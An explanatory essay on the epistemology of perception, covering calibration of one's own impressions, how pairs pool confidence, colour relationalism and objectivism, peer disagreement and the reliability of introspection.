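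Roush (2017) acknowledges in *Bayesian Re-Calibration* that step 3 has a gap. The two facts don't strictly imply that PR(*q*) = *y* unless it is also objectively probable that the woman's confidence is *x*. Roush avoids this problem by using a conditional form of the principle: for any statement B, P(*q* | B and PR(*q* | B) = *y*) = *y*. If B is "my confidence in *q* is *x*", this is already Cal, so step 3 is unnecessary.

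The Principal Principle fails for anyone with further evidence about the outcome. If you have already seen a coin land tails, you shouldn't be 70% confident that it landed heads just because its chance of heads was 70%. Cal has the same limit, and a bystander's report is further evidence of this kind. So the woman should correct her own impression first and then weigh the report. Suppose the correction lowers her confidence that something is burning to 40%, or odds of 2:3, and her husband is as reliable about burning as the bystanders were about voices. If he smells nothing, she should multiply her odds by 0.105, which lowers her confidence to about 7%. If he smells it too, she should multiply them by 18, which raises it to 92%.

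The curve also depends on the circumstances in which she measured it. A woman who kept her record in a busy restaurant kitchen, where things often burn, will be far too worried if she applies the curve in a library, where the starting odds are much lower. She can reuse the likelihood ratio more safely by combining it with the starting odds for the library.

The woman with the reversed headphones can doubt her perception without contradicting herself, because the footsteps *seem* to be on the left but she never has to believe that they are. If she did believe it, she couldn't also consistently think she was wrong. The philosopher Roy Sorensen pointed out that this is true of any belief you know you hold. For the same reason, she should make the correction only once. She measured how often her first impressions were right, not how often her corrected opinions were, so after lowering her confidence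 from 90% to 40% she has no reason to look up 40% on the curve and correct again.

### When the curve is uncertain

Hardly anyone keeps a record like this. Roush deals with uncertainty about the curve by averaging over the possibilities. Her example is a pilot who, like Aisha, is at risk of hypoxia. The pilot is 99% sure she has enough fuel. Suppose half the people at her altitude have hypoxia, so there is an even chance that her confidence is as good as it seems. If it isn't, she has no idea what the right figure is, so she uses 50%, the average of everything from 0 to 100%. Her new confidence should be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 74.5%. If the chance that she is impaired were 70%, it should be about 65%.

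A fallback of 50% is a poor choice for many questions about perception. Suppose a woman is 99% confident from the smell that something is burning, then learns there is an even chance that a virus has ruined her sense of smell. If it has, her impression is no evidence of burning, and she should fall back on how often things burn. If that is 1% of the time, her confidence should drop to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 50%.

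Someone whose perception reliably differs from other people's is in a better position than the pilot, because a reliable difference has a pattern by definition. Hypoxia may produce mistakes that follow no pattern, and then, as Roush notes, there may be no curve to discover. A person who hasn't measured her difference yet can use the averaging method and improve on it as she learns more.

### Anton and Ana

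Philosophers have proposed other rules for people who doubt themselves. In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz (2015) compare some of them using the story of Anton, an anaesthetist who has to choose between dose A and dose B. He studies the patient's medical evidence and correctly concludes that it supports dose B. Then the hospital chef runs in and confesses that he put reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata, and says that doctors under their influence choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were actually ordinary porcini, but neither Anton nor the chef knows this. In the next room, Anton's colleague Ana has misjudged the same evidence and chosen dose A. The chef tells her the same thing.

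In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, White (2009) asks whether people should treat their own beliefs like a thermometer's readings, as more or less reliable signs of the facts. He discusses, without fully endorsing, a rule called guess calibration. Under this rule, your confidence in a conclusion should equal the probability you would have given, before looking at this particular evidence, to getting the answer right. Anton should then be 60% confident in B, and Ana should be 60% confident in A.

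Sliwa and Horowitz object that this makes Anton and Ana equally rational, although only one of them read the evidence properly. They also describe a woman who has never misjudged evidence before and has no reason to expect that she will today. Her evidence supports a claim to degree 0.8, but she misjudges it and becomes 80% confident that the claim is false. Her confidence would be rational under guess calibration, which seems too lenient.

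They prefer evidential calibration. If your evidence in fact favours a claim, your confidence in *that* claim should equal the reliability you would expect of your educated guess. Anton and Ana have the same evidence, and it favours B, so both should be 60% confident in B.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roush replies that Ana can't follow this advice. She thinks the evidence favours A, and knowing that doctors in her state are right 60% of the time doesn't let her find out that she is among the 40% who are wrong. Under Cal, she can start from the confidence she has. If doctors in her state are right 60% of the time however confident they are, Cal leaves her 60% confident in A, as guess calibration does. The two rules differ when reliability varies with confidence. Suppose half the drugged doctors feel 95% sure and are right 70% of the time, while the other half feel 65% sure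 and are right 50% of the time. Guess calibration with the overall figure puts them all at 60%, while under Cal the first group should be 70% confident and the second 50%.

The complaint about Ana is a good one where there is something to misread, such as her charts or Aisha's dials. A false smell of burning is more like the look of the wall under the red light, which was poor evidence for anyone. How strongly the smell suggests that something is burning depends on how often the woman smells burning when something is burning and how often she smells it when nothing is. Her calibration curve summarises those frequencies, so Cal seems the better rule for perception.

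### Combining two people's perceptions

The calculations so far assume that the person knows how reliable the other observer is. In conversation, people often learn only what the other observer thinks and how sure they are. Whether that is enough depends on how different the two observers are.

*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) describes two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed a line. Suppose the foot seems to the first umpire to have landed 1 cm over the line, and his impressions are typically off by 1 cm. To the second, it seems to have landed 5 cm behind the line, but his impressions are typically off by 3.3 cm. Dividing each impression by its usual error gives 1 for the first umpire and about 1.5 for the second. With no other information, the first should therefore be about 84%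 sure that the foot crossed the line, and the second about 93% sure that it didn't. If they share only how sure they are, the second umpire's answer prevails.

If the umpires also tell each other how far off their impressions usually are, they should reach the opposite decision. The best method is to weight each impression by one over the square of its usual error, which gives the first a weight of 1 and the second about 0.09. The total is 1 − (5 × 0.09) = 0.55, which is on the far side of the line. The second umpire's 5 cm figure was mostly noise, but the first couldn't have known that from confidence alone.

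Psychologists have worked out how well each method does in general. Let an observer's sensitivity *s* be one over the usual size of their error, so that a sharper observer has a higher *s*. In a model that Sorkin, Hays and West published in 2001, both people share their signal and its noise. Weighting by one over the squared error makes the squares of the sensitivities add up, which gives

*s*(pair) = √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

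This is never less than the better observer's own sensitivity. In the confidence-sharing model of Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, each person passes on only the ratio of signal to noise. Dividing by the noise gives everyone's ratio the same amount of random variation, namely 1, so the sum of two independent ratios varies by √2. The part of the sum that reflects the world grows with *s*₁ + *s*₂. The sensitivity of the pair is therefore

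*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2

| Sensitivities of the two observers | Signal and noise both shared | Only confidence shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 0.7 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 1 and 0.3 | 1.04 | 0.92 |

For two people of similar ability, the methods perform almost equally well. But if they share only their confidence, and the weaker observer's sensitivity is less than √2 − 1 (about 41%) of the stronger one's, the pair does worse than the stronger observer alone. The stronger observer can always gain a little from a much weaker one if she knows how weak he is, but if she doesn't know, she may do better to judge alone.

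### Tests of the two models

Bahrami and colleagues tested the models on pairs of people looking at faint patterns. Each person saw two displays for 85 milliseconds each and said which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. If the two disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. In the first experiment, 15 pairs of people with fairly similar sensitivities did better together than their better member did alone. This ruled out the simpler ideas that pairs settle disagreements at random or just learn who is better and follow that person.

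In the second experiment, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display on some trials, so that 11 pairs sometimes had very unequal views. When the views were unequal, the pairs got no reliable benefit from talking, and most pairs whose weaker member had less than 40% of the stronger member's sensitivity did worse than the stronger member alone. Pairs that shared signal and noise separately should have gained. The confidence-sharing formula predicts that a pair's advantage over its better member rises linearly as the members become more similar, with a slope and intercept of 0.71. The measured slope was 0.60 and the measured intercept was 0.74.

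Two further experiments separated the effect of talking from that of learning the right answers. Pairs who learned the right answer after every trial, but could tell each other only their choices, did no better than their better member. Pairs who could talk but never learned the right answers still did better than either member. People needed to know how sure the other person was on that trial, as well as whether they had chosen the first or second display.

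Another team found the same pattern in pairs who did not talk. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel, 2021), people settled their disagreements by moving a pair of linked handles, through which each could feel how hard the other was pushing. Of the 17 pairs analysed, the similar ones outperformed their better member, while the dissimilar ones, of which there were only a handful, did worse. The pairs using handles decided in about 3 seconds, whereas talking pairs had needed about 14.

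The loss isn't inevitable, though. In their 2012 study, Bahrami and colleagues gave the same member of each pair the noisy display throughout, so that the difference in ability became obvious. Pairs who talked still did worse than their better member, but pairs who exchanged marks on a five-step confidence scale instead of talking did no worse. One possible reason is the equality bias, a tendency to treat a partner as an equal even when they clearly aren't. Among people with equally good views, however, pairs did best when they only talked, and adding confidence marks made them less successful.

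Going with whoever is surer is even riskier. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, applied that rule to pairs' recorded answers and found that it beat the better member of a pair only when the weaker member had more than about 60% of the better one's sensitivity. Real pairs tended to side with the person whose confidence better distinguished that person's right answers from the wrong ones, which is apparently why they did better than the rule when their members differed in sensitivity.

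Confidence can mislead both people. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which pairs kept relying on confidence when it pointed to the wrong answer, and did worse than individuals. In the paper's own study, 105 pairs answered general knowledge questions, and discussion improved accuracy the most overall. Pairs of people who were habitually unsure of themselves gained just as much from seeing each other's answers and confidence ratings. The questions tested general knowledge rather than perception, and discussion lets people give reasons as well as say how sure they are.

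All of the perceptual experiments used ordinary observers, some of whom viewed degraded displays. The added noise made the displays harder to tell apart, so it resembles a partial loss of discrimination much more than a systematic shift. Pooling opinions does little to correct a systematic shift. By Pezzulo and colleagues' formula for a pair's bias, two equally sensitive people who share their confidence end up with the average of their individual biases. If one person feels every room as three degrees warmer than it is and the other is accurate, their joint judgment will be a degree and a half too high, however many rooms they visit. If the first person subtracts three degrees before they confer, their joint judgment is unbiased and they keep the benefit of having two observers.

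### Learning the correction from other people

A critic might say that correcting one's own perception is only an indirect way of deferring. Dalton learned by asking other people that his perception differed from theirs, and someone who corrects her perception to match what others told her last year seems to depend on them as much as someone who asks them today.

Some people can avoid this dependence. The woman who smelled burning went to look each time, and a gas meter or a thermometer could also provide a check. Even if she has only other people's reports, she can use them for a while to learn how to correct her own perception, and then judge without them.

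Even if the woman with the reversed headphones doesn't know about the fault, she can discover it by comparing her impressions with her friend's reports. She notes which side each sound seems to come from, and then asks him. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of the time. If she knows that he is right 80% of the time, she can find how often her own impression is correct, *r*, by solving 0.8*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*) = 0.26, which gives *r* = 0.1. His reports are wrong 20% of the time, but they still show her that her own impressions are wrong 90% of the time. Once she reverses her impressions, she will be right more often than he is and will no longer need to ask him.

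She doesn't need to know exactly how reliable he is. If she wrongly took him to be infallible, she would think her impressions were correct 26% of the time instead of 10%. She would still reverse them and be right 90% of the time, but she would expect to be right only 74% of the time. She does need some reason to think he is right more often than not, and checking him against her own uncorrected hearing would be circular.

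A hundred comparisons would be plenty to tell reversed headphones from useless ones. The rate of agreement would usually fall within about 4 percentage points of 26%, which would give her own accuracy to within about 7 points. Measuring a shift can take even fewer comparisons. If a man feels rooms as three degrees warmer than his wife does on average, and the difference typically varies by two degrees from one occasion to the next, 25 comparisons will give him the average to within about 0.4 degrees.

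Bahrami and colleagues suggest that other people's confidence may play a similar part in ordinary learning, substituting for feedback when nobody can find out the right answer. The pairs who outperformed their better member without ever learning the answers fit this idea. But they kept deciding together, so the result doesn't show that either member became a better judge alone.

The method fails if the other person shares the fault. If the friend's headphones were reversed too, they would agree most of the time, and she would conclude that nothing needed correcting. Dalton would have learned little about his colour vision by comparing notes only with his brother. Comparisons also can't create information that isn't in the experience. The man frying burgers will find that his guesses match his wife's verdicts no more often than chance, so he should keep asking her.

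He might find another cue, however. If he presses each burger before she tells him whether it is cooked, he may learn how firm a cooked one feels, and after a few weeks he could stop asking. He would then have used her reports about colour to train his sense of touch, which was never at fault.

A correction can also go out of date. Hearing changes with age, and illness can alter the sense of smell, so a person who judges alone should still check their perceptions against other people's from time to time. If the woman turns her headphones the right way round but keeps reversing what she hears, she will go from being right 90% of the time to being wrong 90% of the time.

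## The case for standing by one's own experience

A man who subtracts three degrees from how warm a room feels assumes that the room is cooler than it feels to him. At least for colours, some philosophers deny that there is always an error to correct. A perceiver may also be in a minority because she notices more than other people do. Some philosophers also think that a person with good grounds for a belief may keep it even when she has been given reason to doubt herself. These arguments are independent and support different people.

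### Two normal observers and one chip

In *Unknowable Color Facts*, Cutter imagines Norma and Norm looking at the same colour chip in good light. To Norma it looks *unique green*, which is green with no trace of yellow or blue. To Norm it looks slightly yellowish, and it would look the same to him tomorrow, so the difference is reliable. Both pass the standard tests of colour vision, and neither has a deficiency. Real pairs like them are common, because healthy eyes differ in the pigment of the lens, the proportions of the cone types and the wavelengths to which each type responds.

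Suppose one person sees a colour chip as unique green, with no trace of blue or yellow, and another sees it as yellowish green. It is hard to say who sees it correctly. If both do, the chip is both colours all over at the same time, which sounds impossible. If neither does, then probably nobody sees its exact colour correctly. That suggests it doesn't have one, and the same reasoning would apply to everything else that looks coloured. If only one does, any choice between them looks arbitrary.

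Cohen, in *Color Relationalism*, argues that Norma and Norm are both right. Any fact about Norma's eyes or brain that seems to favour her experience has a counterpart in Norm's, so Cohen sees no principled way to prefer either. He avoids the contradiction by treating colours as relations. The chip can be unique green for Norma in this light and yellowish green for Norm, just as Aristotle can be Alexander's teacher without being anyone else's. Cohen applies the same reasoning to one person who sees the same strip of colour against two backgrounds. The strip looks greener on a yellowish background and yellower on a greenish one, and he thinks both appearances are accurate.

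If Cohen is right, Norm has no reason to defer to Norma about the exact shade. He can accept that the chip is unique green for her and still believe that it is yellowish green for him. If he deferred to her report and came to believe that the chip was unique green for him, he would replace a true belief with a false one.

Cohen argues that people can still be corrected, as Dalton could be when he called a green tablecloth brownish red, because in conversation they seldom talk about an object's colour only for one perceiver in one light. When someone says "it's red", she means roughly that it is red for the perceivers and in the conditions that matter in this conversation. Similarly, "the car is doing 60 miles an hour" means 60 relative to the road, though nobody adds that. Cohen gives the example of car parks lit by low-pressure sodium lamps, which distort colours. A driver who doesn't know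 about the lamps may correctly see that a car is grey for him in that light, but he may be wrong if he concludes that it is grey in the ordinary sense.

When Dalton told a draper that a cloth was brownish red, he was probably making a claim about how it looked to most people, and they knew that better than he did. A relationalist can say that he should defer to them on that claim but keep his own opinion about how the cloth looked to him.

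### Colours nobody can know

Objectivists think things have their colours independently of anyone who looks at them. Many identify a colour with a type of reflectance, which is the share of light a surface reflects at each wavelength. On the simplest version of this view, at most one of Norma and Norm sees the exact shade correctly. Most people must then be slightly wrong about exact shades most of the time. Cutter thinks objectivists can accept this, because the same people are still right that the chip is green, and because experiments show that vision also distorts angles slightly.

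These objectivists answer the complaint that choosing Norma or Norm would be arbitrary by declining to choose. They say that one of the two is right and that we may never find out which. The philosophers Alex Byrne and David Hilbert compare us to imaginary creatures with built-in thermometers whose readings differ by a degree or so from one creature to the next. The creatures might never learn whose thermometer was correct, but one of them could still be correct.

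Cohen, in *Color and Perceptual Variation Revisited*, calls this unwarranted optimism. People have looked for several hundred years for something that makes one normal observer right and another wrong, and have found nothing. Evolution doesn't settle who is right, since human eyes evolved under many kinds of light, at many distances and against many backgrounds. An extra sense for colour wouldn't necessarily help either. It might vary between people as sight does and add to the disagreement, and even if it didn't, we would still need a reason to trust it over our eyes.

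But some objectivists think the dispute about unique green has distracted people from a question they can answer by looking, which is whether two things match. Norma and Norm may disagree about where the chip belongs on a colour chart, yet compare it with a painted wall in daylight and by lamplight and agree that the two are the same colour. The obvious explanation is that the chip and the wall share a property that doesn't depend on either observer. If colours were relations to perceivers, Norma would mean that the two match for her and Norm that they match for him, and their agreement would be something of a coincidence. Cohen can say that they are both talking about how things look to ordinary people, but this seems less natural when each has just checked for themselves.

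The question about matching also has a clearer answer when people disagree. If two surfaces reflect light differently, and one person sees a difference between them side by side in the same light, she has detected something real, and a person who sees no difference may have missed it. Dalton therefore had good reason to believe his friends when they said the laurel leaf and the sealing wax were different colours, whichever theory of colour is true.

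Suppose that Norma and Norm disagree about the exact shade of a chip, that one of them is right, and that nothing indicates which. Norm then has a 50% chance of being right whether he trusts his own eyes or adopts Norma's view. Asking a hundred more people would help only if their errors were centred on the true shade, and nobody can check that. Norm should be less sure that the chip is yellowish, but he has no reason to become sure that it isn't.

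Cutter's main argument is that relationalism implies unknowable colour facts just as objectivism does, although critics of objectivism often treat such facts as a reason to prefer a view like Cohen's. Suppose one chip looks unique green to you and a slightly different chip looks unique green to Norma. If colours depend on how things look to people, your chip is the same colour for you as hers is for her only if your two experiences are alike. Norma might be a botanist who uses greens to recognise leaves, and nobody knows whether that changes how green looks to her. Nor does anybody know whether ants have experiences at all, and so whether anything is coloured for them.

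Even if a laboratory recorded exactly how much light the chip reflects at every wavelength, we still wouldn't know whether *that* reflectance is unique green. Cutter concludes that every major theory of colour has this problem except the theory that nothing is coloured. He still thinks we can know ordinary colours, and that Norma and Norm both know the chip is green.

### The standard observer

People still need to use colour words in the same way to wire plugs and order paint. Colour scientists use a *standard observer*, a table of averaged human responses to light, and have drawn up different ones for different purposes. These tables give no reason to think that the average person sees colours correctly. Most people will see a little green or red in whichever yellow the average observer would call pure.

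Norm can still order the paint by its standard name. In doing so, he believes only that the standard puts the chip in a certain category, and the standard determines that. He isn't deferring to anyone about how the chip looks, or about its true colour if it has one. Time zones work in a similar way. People in a town near the edge of its zone meet for lunch at noon by the clock, even though the sun may be highest at half past twelve. This doesn't mean they have misperceived the sun.

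The argument extends beyond exact shades of colour to some complaints about heat and noise. If a woman who finds every room cold says that this one is too cold for her, her family's comfort is no evidence against her, though a thermometer could prove her wrong if she said it was 16 degrees. But the argument doesn't help a woman who hears someone call her name in an empty house, because whether anybody called doesn't depend on who was listening.

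### Noticing what others miss

When people disagree about whether there is a gas leak, someone must be wrong, but the minority may be right. In Hume's story of the wine barrel, two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen found different faults in the same wine. One tasted iron and the other leather, and both were right, because the barrel contained a key on a leather thong. The difference between their reports made it less likely that one man had copied the other, and was no reason to dismiss them both.

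The other drinkers' failure to taste anything was poor evidence, because they would probably have tasted nothing whether or not the key was there. Suppose one barrel in 50 is tainted. Each kinsman reports an odd taste 80% of the time when a barrel is tainted and 5% of the time when it isn't, so each report multiplies the odds of a taint by 16. Two independent reports raise the odds from 1:49 to about 5.2:1, or 84%. Then ten other people taste the wine and notice nothing. If each would notice a taint only 2% of the time, and report one by mistake 1% of the time, their ten denials lower the probability only to about 83%. If each would notice a taint half the time, with the same rate of mistakes, the ten denials lower it to less than 1%.

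Hume required a good palate to be so fine that nothing escaped it and "so exact as to perceive every ingredient in the composition". A man who complained of leather in every barrel would have been right about the one that contained it, without having an exact palate. Hume's test was whether a taster could pick out several flavours mixed in small amounts, since almost anyone can recognise a strong flavour by itself. He also saw that a delicate palate could be "a great inconvenience" to its owner and his friends.

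In colour vision, someone with a supposed deficiency can notice more than other people. A cone cell's response depends on the total light it absorbs, so different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same response. Suppose cloth A reflects 20, 40 and 20 units of light in three neighbouring bands of the spectrum, and cloth B reflects 30, 20 and 30. If an ordinary middle-wavelength cone responds with a strength of 9, 6 and 3 to each unit in those bands, its response to A is (20 × 9) + (40 × 6) + (20 × 3) = 480, and its response to B is also 480.

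| Type of cone | Response per unit of light in each band | Response to cloth A | Response to cloth B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary middle-wavelength | 9, 6, 3 | 480 | 480 |
| Long-wavelength | 5, 7, 9 | 560 | 560 |
| Altered middle-wavelength | 6, 8, 5 | 540 | 490 |

The figures are invented, and they leave out the short-wavelength cones, which hardly respond in this part of the spectrum. The two cloths look identical to someone with ordinary cones, but an anomalous trichromat who has the altered cone in place of the ordinary middle-wavelength one can tell them apart. Bosten, Robinson and colleagues reported in 2005 that people with this kind of vision can distinguish some colours that look the same to everyone else. If a man with this vision says that a patch on a khaki jacket doesn't match the rest, he shouldn't change his mind just because his friends can't see the difference.

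Dichromats, who have only two cone types, can gain in another way. Morgan, Adam and Mollon (1992) asked people to find a patch of texture whose elements differed from the background in size or direction. Randomly colouring the elements red and green made the task harder for people with ordinary vision but not for dichromats, who barely saw the colours. It isn't clear how much this helps outdoors. The colour-deficient people who searched the meadow for sweets did no better than the controls, even when the sweets were yellow.

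The best-known recent case is that of Joy Milne, a retired Scottish nurse who noticed a musky smell on her husband years before doctors diagnosed his Parkinson's disease. Researchers in Edinburgh gave her 12 T-shirts to sniff, six worn by people with Parkinson's and six by people without it. She picked out all six patients and one of the others, scoring 11 out of 12. Someone guessing would do that well about three times in a thousand. Some months later, the man she had apparently got wrong told the researchers he had just been diagnosed with the disease. If she had deferred to their records about his shirt, she would have given up a true belief.

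People retell stories like Milne's because the minority turned out to be right. A woman who smells smoke that isn't there may feel just as sure, but no test will prove her right. Some people who notice more are also readier to say yes, like the people with hallucinatory experiences who caught more of the real speech but also reported more that wasn't there. Milne's confidence alone therefore gave her little reason to stand by what she smelled. Her score on the shirts gave her a good reason, but only for that smell. Likewise, the man with the khaki jacket should trust himself about the patch but still ask somebody about the burger.

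### The dean on the quad

The philosopher Richard Feldman described a case in which neither person has a better record. Two people stand at a window and look out at a college quad. They have equally good eyesight and know each other to be honest. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the lawn, while the other seems to see nobody there. Each has a reasonable belief before they speak, but Feldman thought that once they discover the disagreement, both should suspend judgment.

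Many people find this hard to accept. If you can see the dean plainly, you may be inclined to conclude that something is wrong with your friend. Jennifer Lackey argues that this may sometimes be justified, because you know that you are sincere, that you are awake and that you actually looked. You can't be as sure about your friend, who might be joking or might have glanced at the wrong lawn. Even if the two of you were equals before the disagreement, you can rule out such explanations more confidently for your own report than for your friend's.

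Lackey's point can make a large difference. Suppose the dean is on the quad half the time and each person misperceives 1% of the time. Your friend has a further 4% chance of giving the wrong answer because he is joking or didn't look properly, so he is wrong 5% of the time. You see the dean, but your friend says nobody is there. The odds that the dean is there are (99 × 5):(1 × 95), or about 5.2:1, which is 84%. Your friend can reason in the same way about you and be 84% sure that the quad is empty. Both of you are reasonable, because each has information that the other lacks.

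The extra 4% doesn't last very long, though. If your friend convinces you that he is serious and has looked again, you are back at 50%, as Feldman said. If he doesn't, but another person at the window independently says that the lawn is empty, your confidence drops to about 22%, because it is much less likely that both of them are joking.

Lackey's reason is also much weaker for someone who knows that she sees or hears things that aren't there, because knowing that she isn't lying doesn't rule out the most likely explanation of her mistake. A voice hearer can be sincere and attentive when she reports a voice. If her false alarm rate is 20% and her hit rate is 95%, the same calculation gives odds of (95 × 5):(20 × 95), or 1:4, that the voice was real, even with the 4% allowance for a joking friend.

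### Keeping a belief despite doubts about oneself

Some philosophers think a person can keep a well-founded belief even after getting good reason to doubt her judgment of the evidence. Suppose an experienced forager correctly identifies a mushroom as a chanterelle from its colour, smell and ridges. A friend then tells her that her new medicine makes people misidentify plants and fungi half the time while still feeling sure. The friend is mistaken, but the forager has no reason to suspect that. Her position is like that of the pilot at risk of hypoxia.

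The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of defending her if she still believes that it is a chanterelle. On the *steadfast view*, she should also still believe that her evidence supports this, and dismiss the warning. Michael Titelbaum and Declan Smithies have defended versions of this view, and Thomas Kelly seemed to favour it in early work on disagreement. On the *level-splitting view*, which Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson have defended, she should treat the two bodies of evidence separately. The ridges and the smell still support the belief that it is a chanterelle, and the friend's warning supports the belief that she can't judge such evidence at the moment, so she should believe both.

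Lasonen-Aarnio argues that making exceptions to a rule for self-doubt leads to a regress. Suppose the forager follows the rule "if a mushroom has these features, believe that it is a chanterelle". Someone who thinks she should give way to the warning might add "unless you have reason to doubt your judgment". But she could also get reason to doubt whether she is applying the amended rule correctly, which would call for another exception, and so on endlessly. To stop, we must accept some rule that no doubt about oneself can override, and Lasonen-Aarnio asks why it couldn't be the original one. Darren Bradley has replied by defending a single rule that already accounts for all such doubts and gives the right response to every situation. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks such a rule would be too complicated for anyone to grasp.

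The principle that people should give way when others disagree with them can also undermine itself. Philosophers disagree about whether disagreement should change a person's beliefs, so someone who thinks it should, and who respects her opponents, has reason to doubt the principle. If she gives it up, she no longer has to give way about anything, including the principle itself. Adam Elga would exempt the principle from doubt. David Christensen thinks it can apply to people even while they reasonably doubt it.

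The usual objection to the steadfast forager is that she is dogmatic. If she cooked the mushrooms for her family after that warning, we would think her reckless even though she had read the evidence correctly, because she was in no position to know that the warning was false. Another forager who had misjudged a poisonous mushroom would feel equally entitled to ignore such a warning.

The level-splitter takes the warning seriously but ends up in the strange position of believing both that the mushroom is a chanterelle and that her evidence probably doesn't support that. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, by analogy with doing what you think you shouldn't. If asked why she believed it was a chanterelle, she could only point to evidence she thinks is probably no good. Sophie Horowitz has argued that if this is reasonable once, it ought to be reasonable many times. The forager could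 then identify 50 mushrooms, believe each identification, count 50 successes and conclude that the medicine has had no effect on her. That would be absurd, because she would only have checked her judgment against itself.

However, it is difficult to ban epistemic akrasia altogether. Timothy Williamson introduced an example in which Chloe looks at a clock with no marks on its face and only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20 minutes past. She can't see this exactly, so she should be most confident in the true position and less confident in its neighbours. Say she should be 60% confident in 20, and 20% confident in each of 19 and 21.

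Chloe can work out that if the hand is really at 19 or 21, she ought to be only 20% confident in 20. Her best estimate of how confident she ought to be in 20 is therefore (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.2), or 44%. Yet she is 60% confident, which is the right level as the case is described. Some philosophers deny that such a case is possible, because they think a rational person can't be uncertain about what her evidence supports. If it is possible, a person can reasonably hold a belief more firmly than she thinks her evidence warrants. The forager isn't much like Chloe, though. Chloe is too confident in 20 only if the hand is somewhere else, whereas the forager has been told that her confidence is no guide to anything.

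This debate matters less than it might seem for most people whose perception reliably differs, because it concerns someone who has good evidence and is wrongly told that she can't assess it. A steadfast philosopher can accept that a false smell of burning was never good evidence. These views could instead help people whose perception is good but unfairly distrusted, such as a colour-deficient man whose family laugh at him when he calls a shirt blue. Even he would do better to find out how often he is right about blue than to ignore his family on principle.

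### Reports about inner experience

Dalton's friends could see the tablecloth as well as he could, but not how it looked to him. How something looks to a person is presumably the last thing on which that person should defer to others. But Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people make large mistakes about their current experience, even when they reflect on it calmly.

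In one of his examples, Schwitzgebel asks people how much of a desk appears sharp at once when they look at it. Most think that a fairly wide area does, perhaps a square foot. But the eye picks up fine detail only within one or two degrees of the centre of gaze, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. If you stare straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, you have to move it almost to the centre before you can tell a jack from a queen.

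This alone doesn't prove that the rest of the desk *looks* blurred, since the brain might fill in the detail. So Schwitzgebel asks people to keep their eyes on one point while attending to how things look elsewhere, and most of them decide they were wrong before. He suspects they had looked straight at the stapler and then the pen, found each one sharp, and concluded that everything looked sharp at once. Perhaps they were right the first time and the exercise misled them. Either way, they were badly wrong at some point about an experience they have all day.

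Experts don't seem to do much better. In 2002, participants at a seminar for philosophers of mind spent a week on whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond any mental pictures, inner speech or emotions that go with it. At the end, 17 said it does and 8 said it doesn't. Unless people's minds differ enormously, many of them were mistaken about their own experience. Schwitzgebel thinks people are confident about their inner lives mainly because nobody ever proves them wrong.

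Sometimes another person does know better. Schwitzgebel's wife, who can read his face, tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He considers the question honestly, finds no anger and says so, but he reports that he is usually wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Can People Be Honestly Wrong About Their Own Experiences?* interprets similar cases differently. A man who says he is no longer angry with his father, but storms off whenever someone mentions his father, may be describing his conscious feelings accurately. He has a tendency to react badly, but doesn't feel it as anger. On this interpretation, his family could be right about how he will behave without his being wrong about how he feels. Schwitzgebel allows for such cases but sees no reason to think that all cases are like this.

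*On the Unreliability of Introspection* accepts that people make the mistakes Schwitzgebel describes, but defends a more limited kind of authority over one's own experience. If someone threatens you with a red-hot poker and then touches the back of your neck with an ice cube, you may believe for a moment that you feel burning heat. You are wrong, but your sensation of cold still justifies believing that you feel cold, and you fail to use that justification because you are frightened. An illusion, by contrast, can give you a good reason to believe something false about the world. If this is correct, having an experience always gives you a reason to describe it truly that nobody else has, although other people can still notice when you have missed it.

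Outsiders usually have much less evidence about a person's experience than a wife has about her husband's face. Two bloggers disagreed about *jhana*, a state of intense pleasure that some people say they can reach by meditating. One commenter, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas*, doubted it because people who claim to reach it are "just saying stuff about their internal state". One of the bloggers, Resident Contrarian, argued that large groups do sometimes make false claims about themselves, citing people on TikTok who say they have several personalities. He thought listeners should be able to remain politely unconvinced.

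Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Resident Contrarian On Unfalsifiable Internal States* replies with cases in which people wrongly doubted others' reports of their inner experience. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton found that some people can't form mental pictures. They had taken "the mind's eye" for a figure of speech, and were sceptical when he told them that other people really see such pictures. A man born without a sense of smell might suppose that everyone else is exaggerating about flowers. Some people with synaesthesia see each numeral in its own colour. Scientists used to dismiss synaesthetes as attention-seekers or people with overactive imaginations. Then the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran showed synaesthetes a page of 5s with a few 2s among them, and they found the 2s faster than other people did.

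Ramachandran's test is persuasive because wanting attention doesn't help anyone find a 2. It doesn't reveal what the colours are like, but it makes their existence hard to doubt. Nobody has an equally good test for jhana, so a listener may reasonably be less sure about it. The doubters point out that outsiders can't check such claims and that groups sometimes say false things about themselves. Those are reasons for a listener to be cautious, but the meditator knows whether she is making it up. A careful question might show that she exaggerated how intense the pleasure was or ran two feelings together, but a stranger's disbelief gives her very little reason to think that she felt nothing.

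A voice hearer has the same authority about what she heard, but only about that. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a hallucination can be exactly like an ordinary perception to the person who has it, and differ only in that nothing outside corresponds to it. Suppose she says that she heard her sister speaking in the hall. Her husband can look and tell her that the hall is empty and her sister is in Leeds. She should probably believe him about the hall. If he adds that she can't have heard anything, he is claiming something he couldn't check.

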